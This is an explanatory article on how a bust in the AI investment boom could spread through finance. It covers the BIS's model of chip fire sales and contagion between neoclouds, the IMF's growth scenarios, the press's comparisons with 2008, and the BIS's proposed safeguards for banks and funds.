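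Losses in the BIS model grow with debt. Suppose a firm owns $10 billion of chips and has borrowed as much as its lenders allow, which is a fixed share of the chips' value. If chip prices fall by 10%, the firm's chips are worth only $9 billion and its debt is over the limit, so it sells some chips to get back within it.

| Debt limit, as a share of the chips' value | Chips the firm has to sell |
|---|---|
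| 30% | $0.4bn |
| 50% | $1.0bn |
| 70% | $2.3bn |
| 80% | $4.0bn |

With a 70% limit, the firm's debt is $0.7 billion too high after the price fall. Each dollar of chips it sells repays a dollar of debt but also lowers the amount it may borrow by 70 cents, so the excess shrinks by only 30 cents. The firm therefore has to sell more than three times the excess. If many firms are selling to few buyers, the price falls again and each firm has to repeat the calculation with fewer chips.

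A firm that has borrowed less than its limit may not have to sell anything. A firm whose loan contract has no such limit doesn't have to sell either, as long as it can make its payments. Fire sales therefore depend on the terms of the loans as well as the amount borrowed.

### How one failure could spread

In the working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul analyzes the financial links between AI firms and finds that the failure of one firm could spread to others, especially in a more concentrated network.

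In a hypothetical example, three neoclouds each have $7 billion of capital to absorb losses. If a different lab owes each neocloud $12 billion, the failure of one lab causes one neocloud to fail. In a more concentrated network, where all three neoclouds depend on the same lab and it owes each of them $12 billion, that lab's failure causes all three to fail.

Spreading the business around helps only up to a point. If each of the three labs owes $4 billion to each neocloud, one lab's failure costs every neocloud $4 billion and they all survive. If two labs fail, every neocloud loses $8 billion and all three fail, whereas in the first network only two would have failed. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in 2015 that in many financial networks, dense links absorb small losses well but pass on large ones.

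A financially strong company can stop the chain by absorbing its losses. If the failed neoclouds owe Nvidia $10 billion for chips, Nvidia loses some money but stays in business. Contagion within the AI sector is therefore most dangerous to companies with little capital, unless losses grow large enough to hurt the hyperscalers and large chip makers too.

### The "AI disappoints" case

The BIS drew two lines from this model in its June graph, "AI delivers" and "AI disappoints". The horizontal axis shows the capital spending that AI firms have committed between 2025 and 2030, from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. The vertical axis shows the sector's net economic surplus, which is its revenue minus its capital spending and debt service. The surplus shrinks as firms commit more, and in bad scenarios it can fall below zero.

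In "AI delivers", firms earn all the revenue they expected. In "AI disappoints", productivity falls by 50% and some of the financing unwinds, with some partnerships between hyperscalers and labs breaking up and firms selling assets in a hurry to repay debt. The calibration draws on deal data and evidence from earlier technology booms, but the chapter does not explain why the fall is exactly 50%.

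The table uses made-up figures to show how the calculation works. Revenue rises with spending, but by less, and it halves when AI disappoints. Debt service includes only interest.

| | $3tn of capital spending | $4tn of capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if AI delivers | $4.5tn | $5.0tn |
| Interest | $0.3tn | $0.5tn |
| Surplus if AI delivers | $1.2tn | $0.5tn |
| Surplus if revenue halves | −$1.05tn | −$2.0tn |

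The larger boom earns less if it goes well and loses more if it goes badly. With $4 trillion of spending, a 10% fall in revenue would eliminate the surplus, compared with a 27% fall with $3 trillion. Broken partnerships and hurried sales would add to the losses in the bottom row. The graph has a single line for the bad case, so readers cannot tell how much of the loss comes from weaker productivity and how much from the unwinding.

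The loss to society is smaller than the loss of surplus suggests, because interest is a cost to AI firms but income to their lenders. The losses would also fall on many investors, and the graph does not show how they would be split between shareholders and lenders.

Spending may already be heading beyond the range of the June graph, which matters if larger booms do end in deeper busts. The BIS marked on the graph a projection of $3 trillion to $4 trillion by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The largest hyperscalers are likely to have spent about $1.2 trillion in 2025 and 2026. If they spent $1 trillion in each of the next four years, the total would reach $5.2 trillion by the end of 2030, though not all of that would be for AI. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports a still higher estimate from Van Nieuwerburgh.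 He expects the United States alone to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of 3.6% of its GDP.

### Will only a few firms win?

Firms in the BIS model compete fiercely because only a few end up dominant. The textbook contest shows how much the number of winners matters. In 1996, Derek Clark and Christian Riis worked out what firms spend when a contest has several winners. Their method gives the following results for five firms and a total prize of $1 trillion.

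| Winners, sharing the prize equally | Each firm spends | Average loss per firm if the prize halves |
|---|---|---|
| One | $160bn | $60bn |
| Two | $135bn | $35bn |
| Three | $104bn | $4bn |

Firms spend less when second or third place is also worth having, and a disappointment then does much less harm.

Analysts disagree about what kind of market AI will become. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) argues that today's leading groups of companies will most likely keep their dominance even if better alternatives appear, because businesses build AI deeply into their software, which makes switching costly. The paper compares this with Google's position in search. A forum essay, *The Warring States Period Frontier Labs Edition*, instead describes a "fluid oligopoly" in which the lead keeps changing hands and profit margins come under pressure. The essay predicts that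 this will continue unless one lab makes a decisive breakthrough in using AI to improve AI.

The pricing evidence fits the essay better, at least for the models themselves, because a lead seems to bring extra profit only briefly. Switching costs could still protect companies that sell finished products to businesses.

A competitive market would not necessarily make the boom safer, though. Firms decide how much to spend based on what they believe, and the BIS says the race may reflect a "perception" that few will win. Suppose all five firms spend $160 billion each because they expect a single winner with a $1 trillion prize. Instead, several survive and cut prices to win customers, and total profit is only $500 billion. The five firms lose an average of $60 billion each, even though the technology has not failed. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also warns that tougher competition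 could lower expected profit margins, reduce investment and set off an abrupt market correction even if AI delivers its productivity gains.

### How specialised are AI chips?

The fire sales in the model depend on AI hardware having few other uses. A data centre full of AI chips is hard to turn into anything else. But Nvidia's chips can run many companies' models, so a smaller cloud company, a university or a bank could use them if the price fell far enough. Chips that a hyperscaler designs for its own data centres would be harder to sell.

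Age may matter more than specialisation. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites technical estimates that AI chips last one to three years. These are based partly on the opinion of one unnamed Google architect, who thought chips running at 60 to 70% of capacity would last one or two years, and three at most. Alphabet's accounts assume that servers and networking equipment last six years. Even a working chip can become uncompetitive, since Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times faster than the older H100.

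If the short estimates of chip life are right, lenders have a problem even without a fire sale. Chips that last three years lose two-thirds of their value in two years, and a fire sale at half price would then remove only another sixth of their original price. Quick repayment protects the lender against both depreciation and a fire sale.

The short life of AI chips also changes who benefits from a bust. When a company sells fibre cheaply, the buyer gains roughly what the seller loses, but more of the money spent on chips would be lost altogether. Kshirsagar and Chen point out that new competitors bought long-lived telecoms assets at fire-sale prices after 2001, but that surplus AI chips would be obsolete too soon to help new firms enter the market.

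### Missing deals and missing lenders

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals, so it reflects real balance sheets but omits private agreements. Network results can be sensitive to a single missing link, and the error could go in either direction. If a lab has an undisclosed second contract, a neocloud that looks safe may depend on the same customer as another neocloud. An undisclosed guarantee from a strong company would make the network safer than it looks.

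The deals also change fast. The working paper came out in July 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the $895 billion it has promised to spend and before the hyperscalers' record bond sales that autumn.

A larger limitation for the BIS warning is that the model covers only the AI sector, with contagion spreading through links between AI firms. It excludes businesses such as supermarket chains and mid-sized manufacturers, along with the banks that lend to them, so it does not show whether their borrowing costs would rise. The model supports the warning's chain of events only up to the point where AI firms and their suppliers lose money. The claim about a general credit freeze rests on the separate evidence from market prices and private-credit loans.

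The damage from a bust depends partly on who financed the boom. *Of AI bubbles and crashes*, a column on the economic policy site VoxEU, argues that policymakers have little reason to worry about a bubble financed by shareholders, even if investors lose heavily, unless it encourages risk-taking elsewhere or AI investment relies on bank credit. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, was also fairly relaxed because of how the boom was financed. He told Reuters that cash-rich companies were paying for it and that it was "not financed by debt" (BusinessWorld, *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*). He expected shareholders to bear the losses. His comments fairly described how most hyperscaler spending was financed then, but they no longer do.

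*Toward a new AI winter* (2026) presents another theoretical model of boom and bust, this one without contests or circular stakes. In it, firms rush to meet growing demand, supply overshoots and investment collapses. Demand then recovers quickly, and the next boom and bust are usually bigger. Over-investment can therefore occur without a winner-take-most market. But the model assumes that hype and reputation drive much of the demand, and an AI boom that rested on steady business use would be less volatile.

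### The IMF's scenarios

The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) is the main official source of figures on how an AI bust might affect the world economy. In its worst AI scenario, world growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. 凤凰网 reports that the IMF does not regard this as a forecast and has not said which of its three AI scenarios is most likely.

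The bust begins when AI falls short of expectations or AI companies earn much less than investors hoped. Investors lose confidence, US investment and Asian exports fall, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. The IMF adds that an advanced AI program getting out of control, or a devastating cyberattack using AI, could also destroy confidence. The BIS's June chapter also discusses cyberattacks, but not as a way the boom could end.

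In the most favourable scenario, companies adopt AI widely and its productivity gains bring strong growth with low inflation. In the remaining scenario, AI works as well as hoped, but chip makers and other suppliers cannot keep up. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth slows for a while before the productivity gains arrive. The BIS also warned of a "supply side roadblock", so both institutions think the boom could cause trouble even if the technology works.

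The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). If growth in 2028 would otherwise have been 3.4% again, the bust would cut it by 1.3 percentage points, to about 2.1%. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1.3% of it is about $1.6 trillion.

Lower spending on data centres cannot account for most of that on its own. Furman put US spending on data centres and their equipment at $840 billion a year, or about 0.7% of world output. If that spending halved and nothing else changed, world output would fall by about 0.35%. This figure includes output lost in Asia as well as in America, because it does not deduct imports. The other 0.95 points would have to come from deeper cuts or from knock-on effects such as lower household spending and more expensive credit. In that respect the IMF's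 scenario resembles the BIS's account, in which the amplifiers cause much of the damage.

The countries that have gained most from the boom would have the most to lose from a bust. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's article, and Japan's were up by a fifth. The article notes that exports have masked weak consumer spending in Asia. Kurtenbach adds that 32 countries account for 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in April, so fewer economies could make up for a slump in those that depend on AI.

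A weaker dollar would spread the losses unevenly. If US share prices fell by 30% and the dollar fell by 10% against the euro, a European shareholder would lose 37% in euros, compared with 30% in dollars. Companies outside the United States that have borrowed in dollars but earn other currencies would find their debts easier to repay, which would limit the damage to credit in those countries.

The IMF measures the bust against an uncertain forecast. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that AI investment was offsetting an energy shock, with oil still above $100 a barrel. The forecast assumes that shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March 2027 and that the boom in AI demand will moderate. An AI bust that came while oil was still scarce would remove that offset while the energy shock continued. The forecast already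 includes some slowdown in AI, so the 1.3 points are in addition to that.

### Milder scenarios

A year earlier, the IMF had published a much smaller estimate. Its *World Economic Outlook* (2025) included a scenario in which AI shares fell moderately and financial conditions tightened. *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026), an IMF article from January, estimates that this would reduce global growth by 0.4%. It also estimates that AI could raise world activity by 0.3% in 2026 if it started to deliver on its promise, so the IMF's estimates of the upside and downside were almost the same size at that time.

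| Source | What goes wrong | Main channels | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026 | AI or its profits fall far short and investors lose confidence | US investment, Asian exports, share prices, the dollar | World growth in 2028 up to 1.3 points lower |
| IMF, October 2025 | AI shares fall moderately | Share prices, financial conditions | World growth 0.4% lower |

The threefold difference arises partly because one scenario describes a moderate correction and the other a collapse, so it does not mean that the IMF thinks the danger has tripled. The boom had also grown in between, which left more investment to lose.

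A fall in share prices could do more damage than it did in the dotcom bust because the US stock market is now larger relative to the economy. The IMF's January article puts the value of US shares at 226% of the country's output, against 132% in 2001. A 20% fall in 2001 would have wiped out wealth equal to about 26% of output. With shares at 226% of output, a fall of less than 12% would do the same.

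Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) go further, arguing that share prices could fall sharply even if investors are valuing AI sensibly. In a blog post of 17 August, summarised in Wealth Professional's *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (2026), they describe a large correction as increasingly likely with or without a speculative bubble. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offer a well-known explanation of how this can happen. While a new technology is small, investors can offset its risks by owning other things. Once the whole economy depends on it, they cannot, so they want a higher return and will pay less for shares. Prices could therefore fall even if the technology succeeds, whereas the BIS's chain of events starts with disappointing returns.

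Private forecasters have also published estimates, some of which deserve caution. In June, The Jakarta Post (2026) carried an opinion column whose author had modelled a 5% drop in US technology investment. In the model, output in the United States, Britain and the euro area fell by up to one percentage point the following year. Even if technology investment amounted to 5% of US output, twice Furman's figure for data centres, a 5% drop would directly remove only 0.25% of that output. The modelled result would require knock-on effects several times larger than the original shock, which is a lot to expect from so small a cut.

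### Bank capital

Stress tests, in which supervisors estimate banks' losses in a hypothetical recession, are a better guide than growth estimates to whether banks could keep lending. The Federal Reserve's 2025 test was not about AI, but it assumed a worse slump than the IMF's AI scenario implies, with US unemployment at 10% and share prices down by half. In the Fed's scenario, the 22 large banks tested lost about $550 billion. Their core capital fell from 13.4% to 11.6% of risk-weighted assets, and every bank stayed above its minimum.

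The result suggests that large US banks could survive an AI bust, which fits the small direct exposures in the private-credit data. It is less reassuring for borrowers, because a bank can pass the test and still turn away new customers to protect its capital, and the funds that lend to many mid-sized companies do not take the test.

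## The comparison with the 2008 financial crisis

The first chapter of the BIS report compares the danger to credit with the 2008 crisis only once. It says large simultaneous falls in shares and corporate credit are rare and cites two precedents, the 2008 crisis and the "dash for cash" of March 2020, when investors sold almost anything they could at the start of the pandemic. It warns that a repricing of risk now, whether caused by higher interest rates or an AI bust, "has the potential to be similarly disruptive ...".

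The word "similarly" refers to both precedents, although one lasted far longer than the other. The sentence describes a kind of disruption in which companies cannot borrow, but does not estimate how deep it would be. For the AI boom itself, the chapter uses canals, railways, electrification and the dotcom years as precedents, not 2008.

### What the press made of it

The BIS's press notice for the report mentions neither 2008 nor March 2020, but some journalists made 2008 their main point. The full headline of The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) adds "as hard as the 2008 financial crisis". The article quotes the BIS as far as "similarly disruptive", then finishes the sentence in its own words, replacing the BIS's reference to a credit freeze with one to 2008. It keeps higher interest rates as a possible trigger but leaves out March 2020 and the BIS's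 remark that such falls are rare.

The Chinese news service 华尔街见闻 went further. Its article attributed to the BIS, in quotation marks, a statement that the shock to credit markets could be comparable to the 2008 global financial crisis, but the chapter contains no such statement. The article's summary warns of a "2008-level credit tsunami".

Most of the other coverage drew its historical comparisons from the chapter's passage on investment booms. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026), Lichtenberg's *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (2026) and Semafor's short item *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) do not mention 2008.

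| | Main historical comparison | Triggers mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, Chapter I | 2008 and March 2020 for credit; four earlier investment booms for AI | AI bust, higher interest rates |
| The Next Web | 2008 | AI bust, higher interest rates |
| 华尔街见闻 | 2008 | AI bust, higher interest rates |
| Axios | Canals, railways, the internet | AI bust, inflation |
| Lichtenberg | Canals, railways, dotcom | AI bust, inflation and higher rates |
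| Semafor | Railways, the internet | AI bust |

The summary of Crosman's *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns* (2026) also refers to canals, railways and the dotcom boom. Two reports from the day of publication opened with the whole list of dangers. Jones's *BIS says debt, AI boom and fragilities raise global risks* (2026) put public debt first, and The Business Times' *AI bust risks ripple effects from growth to credit, BIS says* (2026) listed an AI bust, inflation and fiscal stress together.

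Coverage that left out 2008 could also be inaccurate. Semafor wrote that the AI boom had "dwarfed past bubbles", including railways and the internet. That is true only of growth from each boom's starting level, and BIS economists had put AI spending at half the size of the dotcom boom relative to the economy. Lichtenberg quotes the BIS as writing that the tension between risk appetite and economic danger "could unwind abruptly", but that phrase does not appear in Chapter I. The phrase "cascading defaults", a common way to describe this kind of crisis, is not there either, and the chapter uses "cascading effects" only for the effects of energy costs on consumer prices.

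### How the 2008 crisis reached ordinary companies

American house prices began to fall in 2006, and many people with weak credit histories stopped paying their mortgages. Such "subprime" loans totaled about $1.3 trillion, out of more than $10 trillion of US home loans. In *The Crisis* (2009), Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, compared the $250 billion of losses on subprime loans and securities estimated in October 2007 with the expected loss of world output, which was $4.7 trillion, or almost 19 times as much.

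Short-term borrowing explains much of that difference. Banks had bundled mortgages into securities. They and the vehicles they sponsored held large amounts of these securities, and financed them partly with loans that they had to renew every few days or weeks. One common type of loan was the repurchase agreement, or repo, in which the borrower sells a security and promises to buy it back soon at a slightly higher price. The lender usually advances a little less than the security is worth, and this gap is called the haircut.

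With a haircut of 2%, a bank needs only $2 billion of its own money to hold $100 billion of securities. If lenders raise the haircut to 20%, the same $2 billion supports only $10 billion of securities, so the bank has to find another $18 billion or sell $90 billion of them. In *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012), Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick found that haircuts on repo backed by securitised debt rose from almost nothing in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. Each forced sale lowered the price of securities that other banks held. Lenders could not tell which banks had lost the most, so they pulled back from sound ones as well.

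The banks also had very little capital. Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, had about $31 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money at the end of its 2007 financial year, so a fall of just over 3% in their value would have wiped out the shareholders. Lehman failed on 15 September 2008.

The next day a money-market fund with little more than 1% of its assets in Lehman's debt announced that it could no longer repay investors in full. Investors took more than $300 billion out of similar funds in about a week. Those funds had been buying commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies use to pay wages and suppliers. The run therefore cut off money for companies that had no connection with mortgages.

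Bank lending also fell. Victoria Ivashina and David Scharfstein, in *Bank Lending During the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2010), found that new loans to large companies fell by 47% between the third and fourth quarters of 2008. Banks that got more of their money from deposits cut their lending less.

### How central banks ended the freeze of March 2020

The panic of March 2020 centred on a rush for cash after companies suddenly lost their revenue, rather than on bad debt. As the BIS describes in its second chapter, some investment funds sold government bonds to repay departing investors. Hedge funds that had borrowed to buy such bonds faced margin calls (demands for more collateral) and sold theirs too. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 0.5% to 1.2% in nine days. In most panics it falls, because investors buy those bonds for safety.

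The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero and bought about a trillion dollars of government bonds within weeks. On 23 March 2020 it announced that it would buy corporate bonds, which it had never done before. Companies could borrow again well before the Fed had bought any. Boeing, whose customers had grounded most of their aircraft, sold $25 billion of bonds on 30 April, before the Fed made its first purchases in May. The Fed's holdings under the programme never rose much above $14 billion, so most of the effect came from the promise to buy.

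The table compares credit spreads at the worst point of each episode with those on 4 November 2026, in percentage points. The figures for 2008 and 2020 are from the ICE BofA indices and the latest are from Goldman Sachs, so small differences mean little.

| | Investment-grade bonds | High-yield bonds |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | about 6.6 | about 22 |
| March 2020 | about 4.0 | about 11 |
| November 2026 | about 0.9 | about 3.2 |

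An AI bust as disruptive as March 2020 would shut many companies out of the bond market for a few weeks, while one as disruptive as 2008 would shut them out for months and probably close some banks. The BIS's sentence is compatible with both, so leaving out March 2020 greatly changes its meaning.

### AI debt beside mortgage debt

AI borrowing differs from mortgage lending before 2008 mainly in which lenders would bear the losses and how quickly they might need their money back.

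| | US mortgages, 2007–08 | AI debt, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Households, many with little to spare | Mostly very profitable companies, plus weaker neoclouds, developers and contractors |
| Who holds it | Banks, mortgage agencies, investment funds and bank-sponsored vehicles | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds and private-credit funds |
| How the holders pay for it | Often with short-term loans | Mostly with investors' own money, plus some bank loans |
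| Collateral | Houses, which last for decades | Chips that may last a few years, and buildings |
| What outsiders find hard to see | Which mortgages were in each security, and who held it | Exit clauses, guarantees and private loans |

Small initial losses on AI-related debt would not rule out a wider crisis, since subprime losses were also small at first. No published figure adds up all AI-related debt. Assuming a total of $2 trillion, lenders would lose $240 billion if a fifth of it defaulted and they lost 60% of the defaulted amount. That is close to the first estimates of subprime losses, but it would be less than half as large relative to US output, because the economy has more than doubled in dollar terms since 2007. Defaults on that scale would be severe, because financially strong companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet owe much of the debt.

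A loss does more harm to a lender that has borrowed more. Losing 4% of its assets would make an institution as indebted as Lehman insolvent. A bank with capital worth 8% of its assets would lose half of that capital and have to cut its lending, but it would stay in business. A pension fund or bond fund with no debts would be 4% poorer, and nobody could force it to close. More AI debt is held by funds like these, which is the best reason to expect a milder outcome than in 2008.

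Banks are also in better shape than they were in 2008. The BIS credits the reforms since then with giving them more and better capital, more assets they can sell quickly, and steadier funding. The Federal Reserve's stress test supports this assessment.

#### Where short-term money could still cause trouble

One part of AI finance does resemble what banks did before 2008. They set up vehicles called conduits, which held mortgages and other loans off the banks' balance sheets and sold commercial paper to fund them. The banks promised to step in if investors stopped buying the paper, which happened in August 2007. Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez showed in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013) that the sponsoring banks bore most of the resulting losses and investors in the paper bore very few.

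Like the conduits before the 2008 crisis, the vehicles that own data centres keep debt off a sponsor's balance sheet and often have a bank's promise to lend. But their debt typically runs for years, so they do not need new lenders every week. Many of their guarantees come from hyperscalers and chip makers, which have far more capital relative to their debts than Lehman did. A bank could still have to make a large loan at a bad moment, as the conduits' sponsors did.

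The short-term borrowing that most resembles that of 2008 now finances government bonds. According to the BIS, hedge funds' exposure to US government debt has more than doubled relative to output since 2022. They fund much of this exposure with repo, and in European data about 70% of the dollar repos that lenders arrange directly with hedge funds have no haircut. A fall in AI shares could force these funds to sell government bonds, either by causing losses elsewhere in their portfolios or by making their lenders nervous. Those sales would raise government yields, and companies' borrowing costs would rise with them.

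The BIS estimates that the US Treasury market has a 3.8% chance of coming under stress comparable to 2008 within three months when US public debt is high relative to output, and a 0.3% chance when debt is low. The estimate uses data from 2011 to early 2024. It covers neither corporate credit nor the chance of an AI bust, so it does not supply the probability missing from the chapter on AI.

#### Collateral and secrecy

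AI chips are worse collateral than houses in one respect, because a house that loses a quarter of its value may recover within ten years, while a chip will be scrap by then. Faster repayment makes up for some of this, whereas many subprime borrowers had repaid almost nothing when house prices fell. Chips are also more uniform, so a lender can look up what a given model rents for, whereas each mortgage security was backed by thousands of houses in different towns.

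The closest resemblance to 2008 is the secrecy. In Gorton and Metrick's account, lenders pulled back because they did not know who held the losses. An undisclosed exit clause or an asset pledged twice could make lenders to other data centres just as wary. But they could not demand immediate repayment of a 15-year bond, so the damage would fall on new projects and on debts about to mature.

#### What economists disagree about

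Economists still argue about why the recession after 2008 was so deep, and their answers lead to different views of an AI bust. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, in *House of Debt* (2014), blame household debt above all. Families who had borrowed heavily cut their spending when home values fell, and poorer families cut it most. An AI bust would lack this cause, because companies owe the debt and the households that own the most shares are rich.

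Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the crisis, puts more weight on the panic among lenders. In *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* (2018), he found that measures of the panic predicted the fall in output and employment better than measures of household finances did. On that view, an AI bust could be very damaging only if it caused a run on lenders. AI lenders have mostly long-term funding, which makes a run less likely.

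Others think the parallel deserves more attention. In the essay *Will data centers crash the economy?* (2025), the economist Noah Smith worried that losses on data centres could spread to private-credit funds, and then to the banks and insurers that finance them. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, speaking about private credit to a parliamentary committee in October 2025, said people had been wrong before 2008 to dismiss subprime mortgages as too small to threaten the whole system.

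Bailey's point is a good answer to the argument that AI loans are too small a share of private credit to matter. But it does not show that the rest of the 2008 mechanism is present, and AI debt still depends far less on overnight lenders than mortgage securities did.

Three days after the BIS published its warning, Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reported from Sintra, Portugal, that central bankers thought AI could cause problems in markets and bank lending that they could not yet imagine.

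### Would an AI correction be faster than a banking crisis?

For *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*, published in the South China Morning Post, Wu (2026) interviewed Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific. Zhang said that if there were "any sort of correction", links within the financial system could make the correction "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes". His remark covers any market correction, though the newspaper presented it as a warning about AI. Lichtenberg repeated it without the words "any sort of".

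Wu also attributes a similar prediction to the BIS report, but Chapter I does not compare the speed of an AI bust with that of a banking crisis. The closest statement is in Chapter II, which warns, in discussing government debt, that non-banks can accelerate the spread of stress.

Past episodes partly support Zhang. The 2008 crisis developed slowly. The French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds in August 2007 because it could not value their mortgage securities, and Lehman failed 13 months later. Investment-grade spreads took about 18 months to climb from roughly one percentage point to 6.6. In March 2020, when non-banks did much of the selling, spreads rose from about one point to four in five weeks.

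But bank crises can also be fast. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day in March 2023. Washington Mutual lost less than $17 billion over about ten days in September 2008 before regulators closed it. Mobile banking and social media have made runs faster, so "previous banking crisis episodes" may be a poor guide even to the next banking crisis.

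Some parts of an AI correction would move faster than others. Share prices and credit default swaps can change within minutes, as Oracle's did on 4 December. Private-credit valuations and withdrawals mostly move quarter by quarter. Defaults would probably come last, as they did in the telecoms bust, when they kept rising for more than two years after share prices peaked. Zhang's remark is plausible for market prices and for investors who have borrowed against those assets, but much less plausible for losses on AI loans.

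A fast fall is not necessarily worse than a slow one. The fast fall in 2020 brought an equally fast response, and the freeze ended within weeks.

### Room for a rescue

In March 2020, inflation was below the Federal Reserve's 2% target, so cutting rates and buying bonds did not conflict with controlling inflation. In autumn 2026, the Fed would have had to weigh supporting markets against fighting inflation, although an AI bust would reduce inflation by cutting demand for electricity, chips and construction.

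A central bank can sometimes calm markets while fighting inflation. In September 2022, with British inflation at about 10%, the Bank of England bought £19 billion of government bonds to stop forced selling by funds that served pension schemes. It raised interest rates by 0.75 percentage points a few weeks later and had sold all the bonds by January 2023. The BIS calls this operation a blueprint because it was narrow and had an announced time limit. It warns that bond purchases meant both to calm markets and to support the economy, like those many central banks made in March 2020, can be too large and take too long to reverse.

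Governments have less room to borrow than before. The BIS puts rich countries' average deficit before interest payments, adjusted for the business cycle, at 1.9% of output between 2022 and 2025, compared with 1.1% over the previous two decades. Interest rates on government debt have also risen above economic growth in many countries. If debt equals a year's output and the interest rate is two points below growth, a government can run a deficit of 2% of output before interest without its debt ratio rising. If the rate is one point above growth, it needs a surplus of 1% before interest to keep the ratio from rising.

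A rescue need not add much to that burden. If it cost 5% of output, the government in the second case would need to raise its surplus by 0.05% of output to stabilise the larger debt. Investors' reaction matters more. If worried investors demanded half a percentage point more interest, its yearly interest bill would eventually rise by about 0.5% of output, ten times as much. In an endnote, the BIS says that governments usually recover part or all of their bailout spending within several years. The main cost of a crisis to public finances is lost tax revenue during the slump, and a government loses that revenue whether or not it rescues anyone.

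The law also limits any rescue. Since 2010, the Federal Reserve has needed the Treasury's approval for emergency lending and may lend only through programmes open to many borrowers, so it could not rescue Oracle or CoreWeave alone. It could again offer to buy investment-grade corporate bonds in general, which would help Oracle along with companies outside AI. In 2020 it extended that offer to some companies that had just lost their investment-grade rating. Congress set aside $454 billion that year to back the Fed's emergency programmes, but it might be less willing to do so again if voters saw the money as a bailout for AI.

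Mid-sized companies would be harder to help, because their loans take time to value. The Fed's Main Street programme of 2020 could have supported up to $600 billion of loans to them, but supported only about $17.5 billion before it ended. A rescue modelled on March 2020 would therefore help them less than it would help borrowers that need it less. The BIS is open to letting central banks lend to some non-banks directly, but only if authorities first regulate or at least supervise those firms, since funds that expect to be rescued may take more risk.

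### The BIS's proposed safeguards

The BIS would rather make a rescue unnecessary. Its proposals apply mainly to the later links in the chain, where losses reach lenders.

| Proposal | What it would do | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Basel III, the bank rules agreed after 2008 | Make banks hold enough capital and cash to survive losses | Banks could keep lending when funds and companies draw on credit lines |
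| Minimum haircuts | Limit how much investors can borrow against securities | Fewer forced sales by hedge funds |
| Liquidity rules for open-ended funds | Make funds that allow frequent withdrawals hold more cash or slow withdrawals down | Fewer bond sales when investors leave |
| More central clearing | Put a clearing house between buyer and seller in repo and bond trades | Less fear that a trading partner will fail |
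| Better data | Show supervisors who has lent to whom | Earlier warning, and less distrust of sound lenders |

Minimum haircuts limit the kind of forced selling that ruined many borrowers in 2008. A hedge fund with $100 million can hold $5 billion of bonds if the haircut is 2%. If lenders then double the haircut to 4%, the fund has to sell half of them. If a rule had required 4% from the start, the fund would have held only $2.5 billion and would not have to sell anything. A few nervous lenders could still ask for more than the minimum, but the increase would be proportionally smaller because the haircut would start higher.

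Some traders argue that lenders already protect themselves by looking at a fund's whole portfolio, where some positions offset others. The BIS responds that a dealer often sees only part of it, and that positions that usually offset each other can all lose money in a crisis. It accepts that a single minimum haircut for every trade would be clumsy, because in many repos the haircut protects the cash borrower.

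Central clearing also has drawbacks. A clearing house can cancel out offsetting trades between many dealers, which frees them to do more business, and it can charge the largest hedge funds the same haircut as everyone else. But if nearly all trades passed through it, its failure would be a disaster. It would also demand more collateral when markets became volatile, which might force the sales that the other rules try to prevent.

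#### The case against bank-style rules for funds

The main objection to extending bank rules to closed-end private-credit funds is that their investors have agreed to wait years for their money and to accept losses. A bank promises to repay depositors in full at any time, and governments insure many of those deposits, so taxpayers have a stake in how much risk banks take. Making these funds hold capital as banks do would raise the cost of loans to mid-sized companies, some of which turned to funds because banks would not lend to them.

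The BIS's principle of "congruent regulation" partly addresses this objection. It would apply similarly strict rules to institutions that pose similar risks, whatever their legal form. A closed-end fund with little debt cannot suffer a run and would need only light rules. A hedge fund that borrows 50 times its own money every night would need strict ones. Non-traded BDCs, which let investors withdraw money every quarter, would fall somewhere in between.

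That principle is hard to apply. The BIS admits that authorities struggle to measure how much danger a particular fund adds to the whole system, and that several agencies often share the job even within one country. Stricter bank rules can also move risk instead of removing it. According to the BIS, regulation after 2008 helped make it more expensive for banks to hold large stocks of bonds, and hedge funds took over part of that role. Completing Basel III without matching rules for funds could send more lending to private credit.

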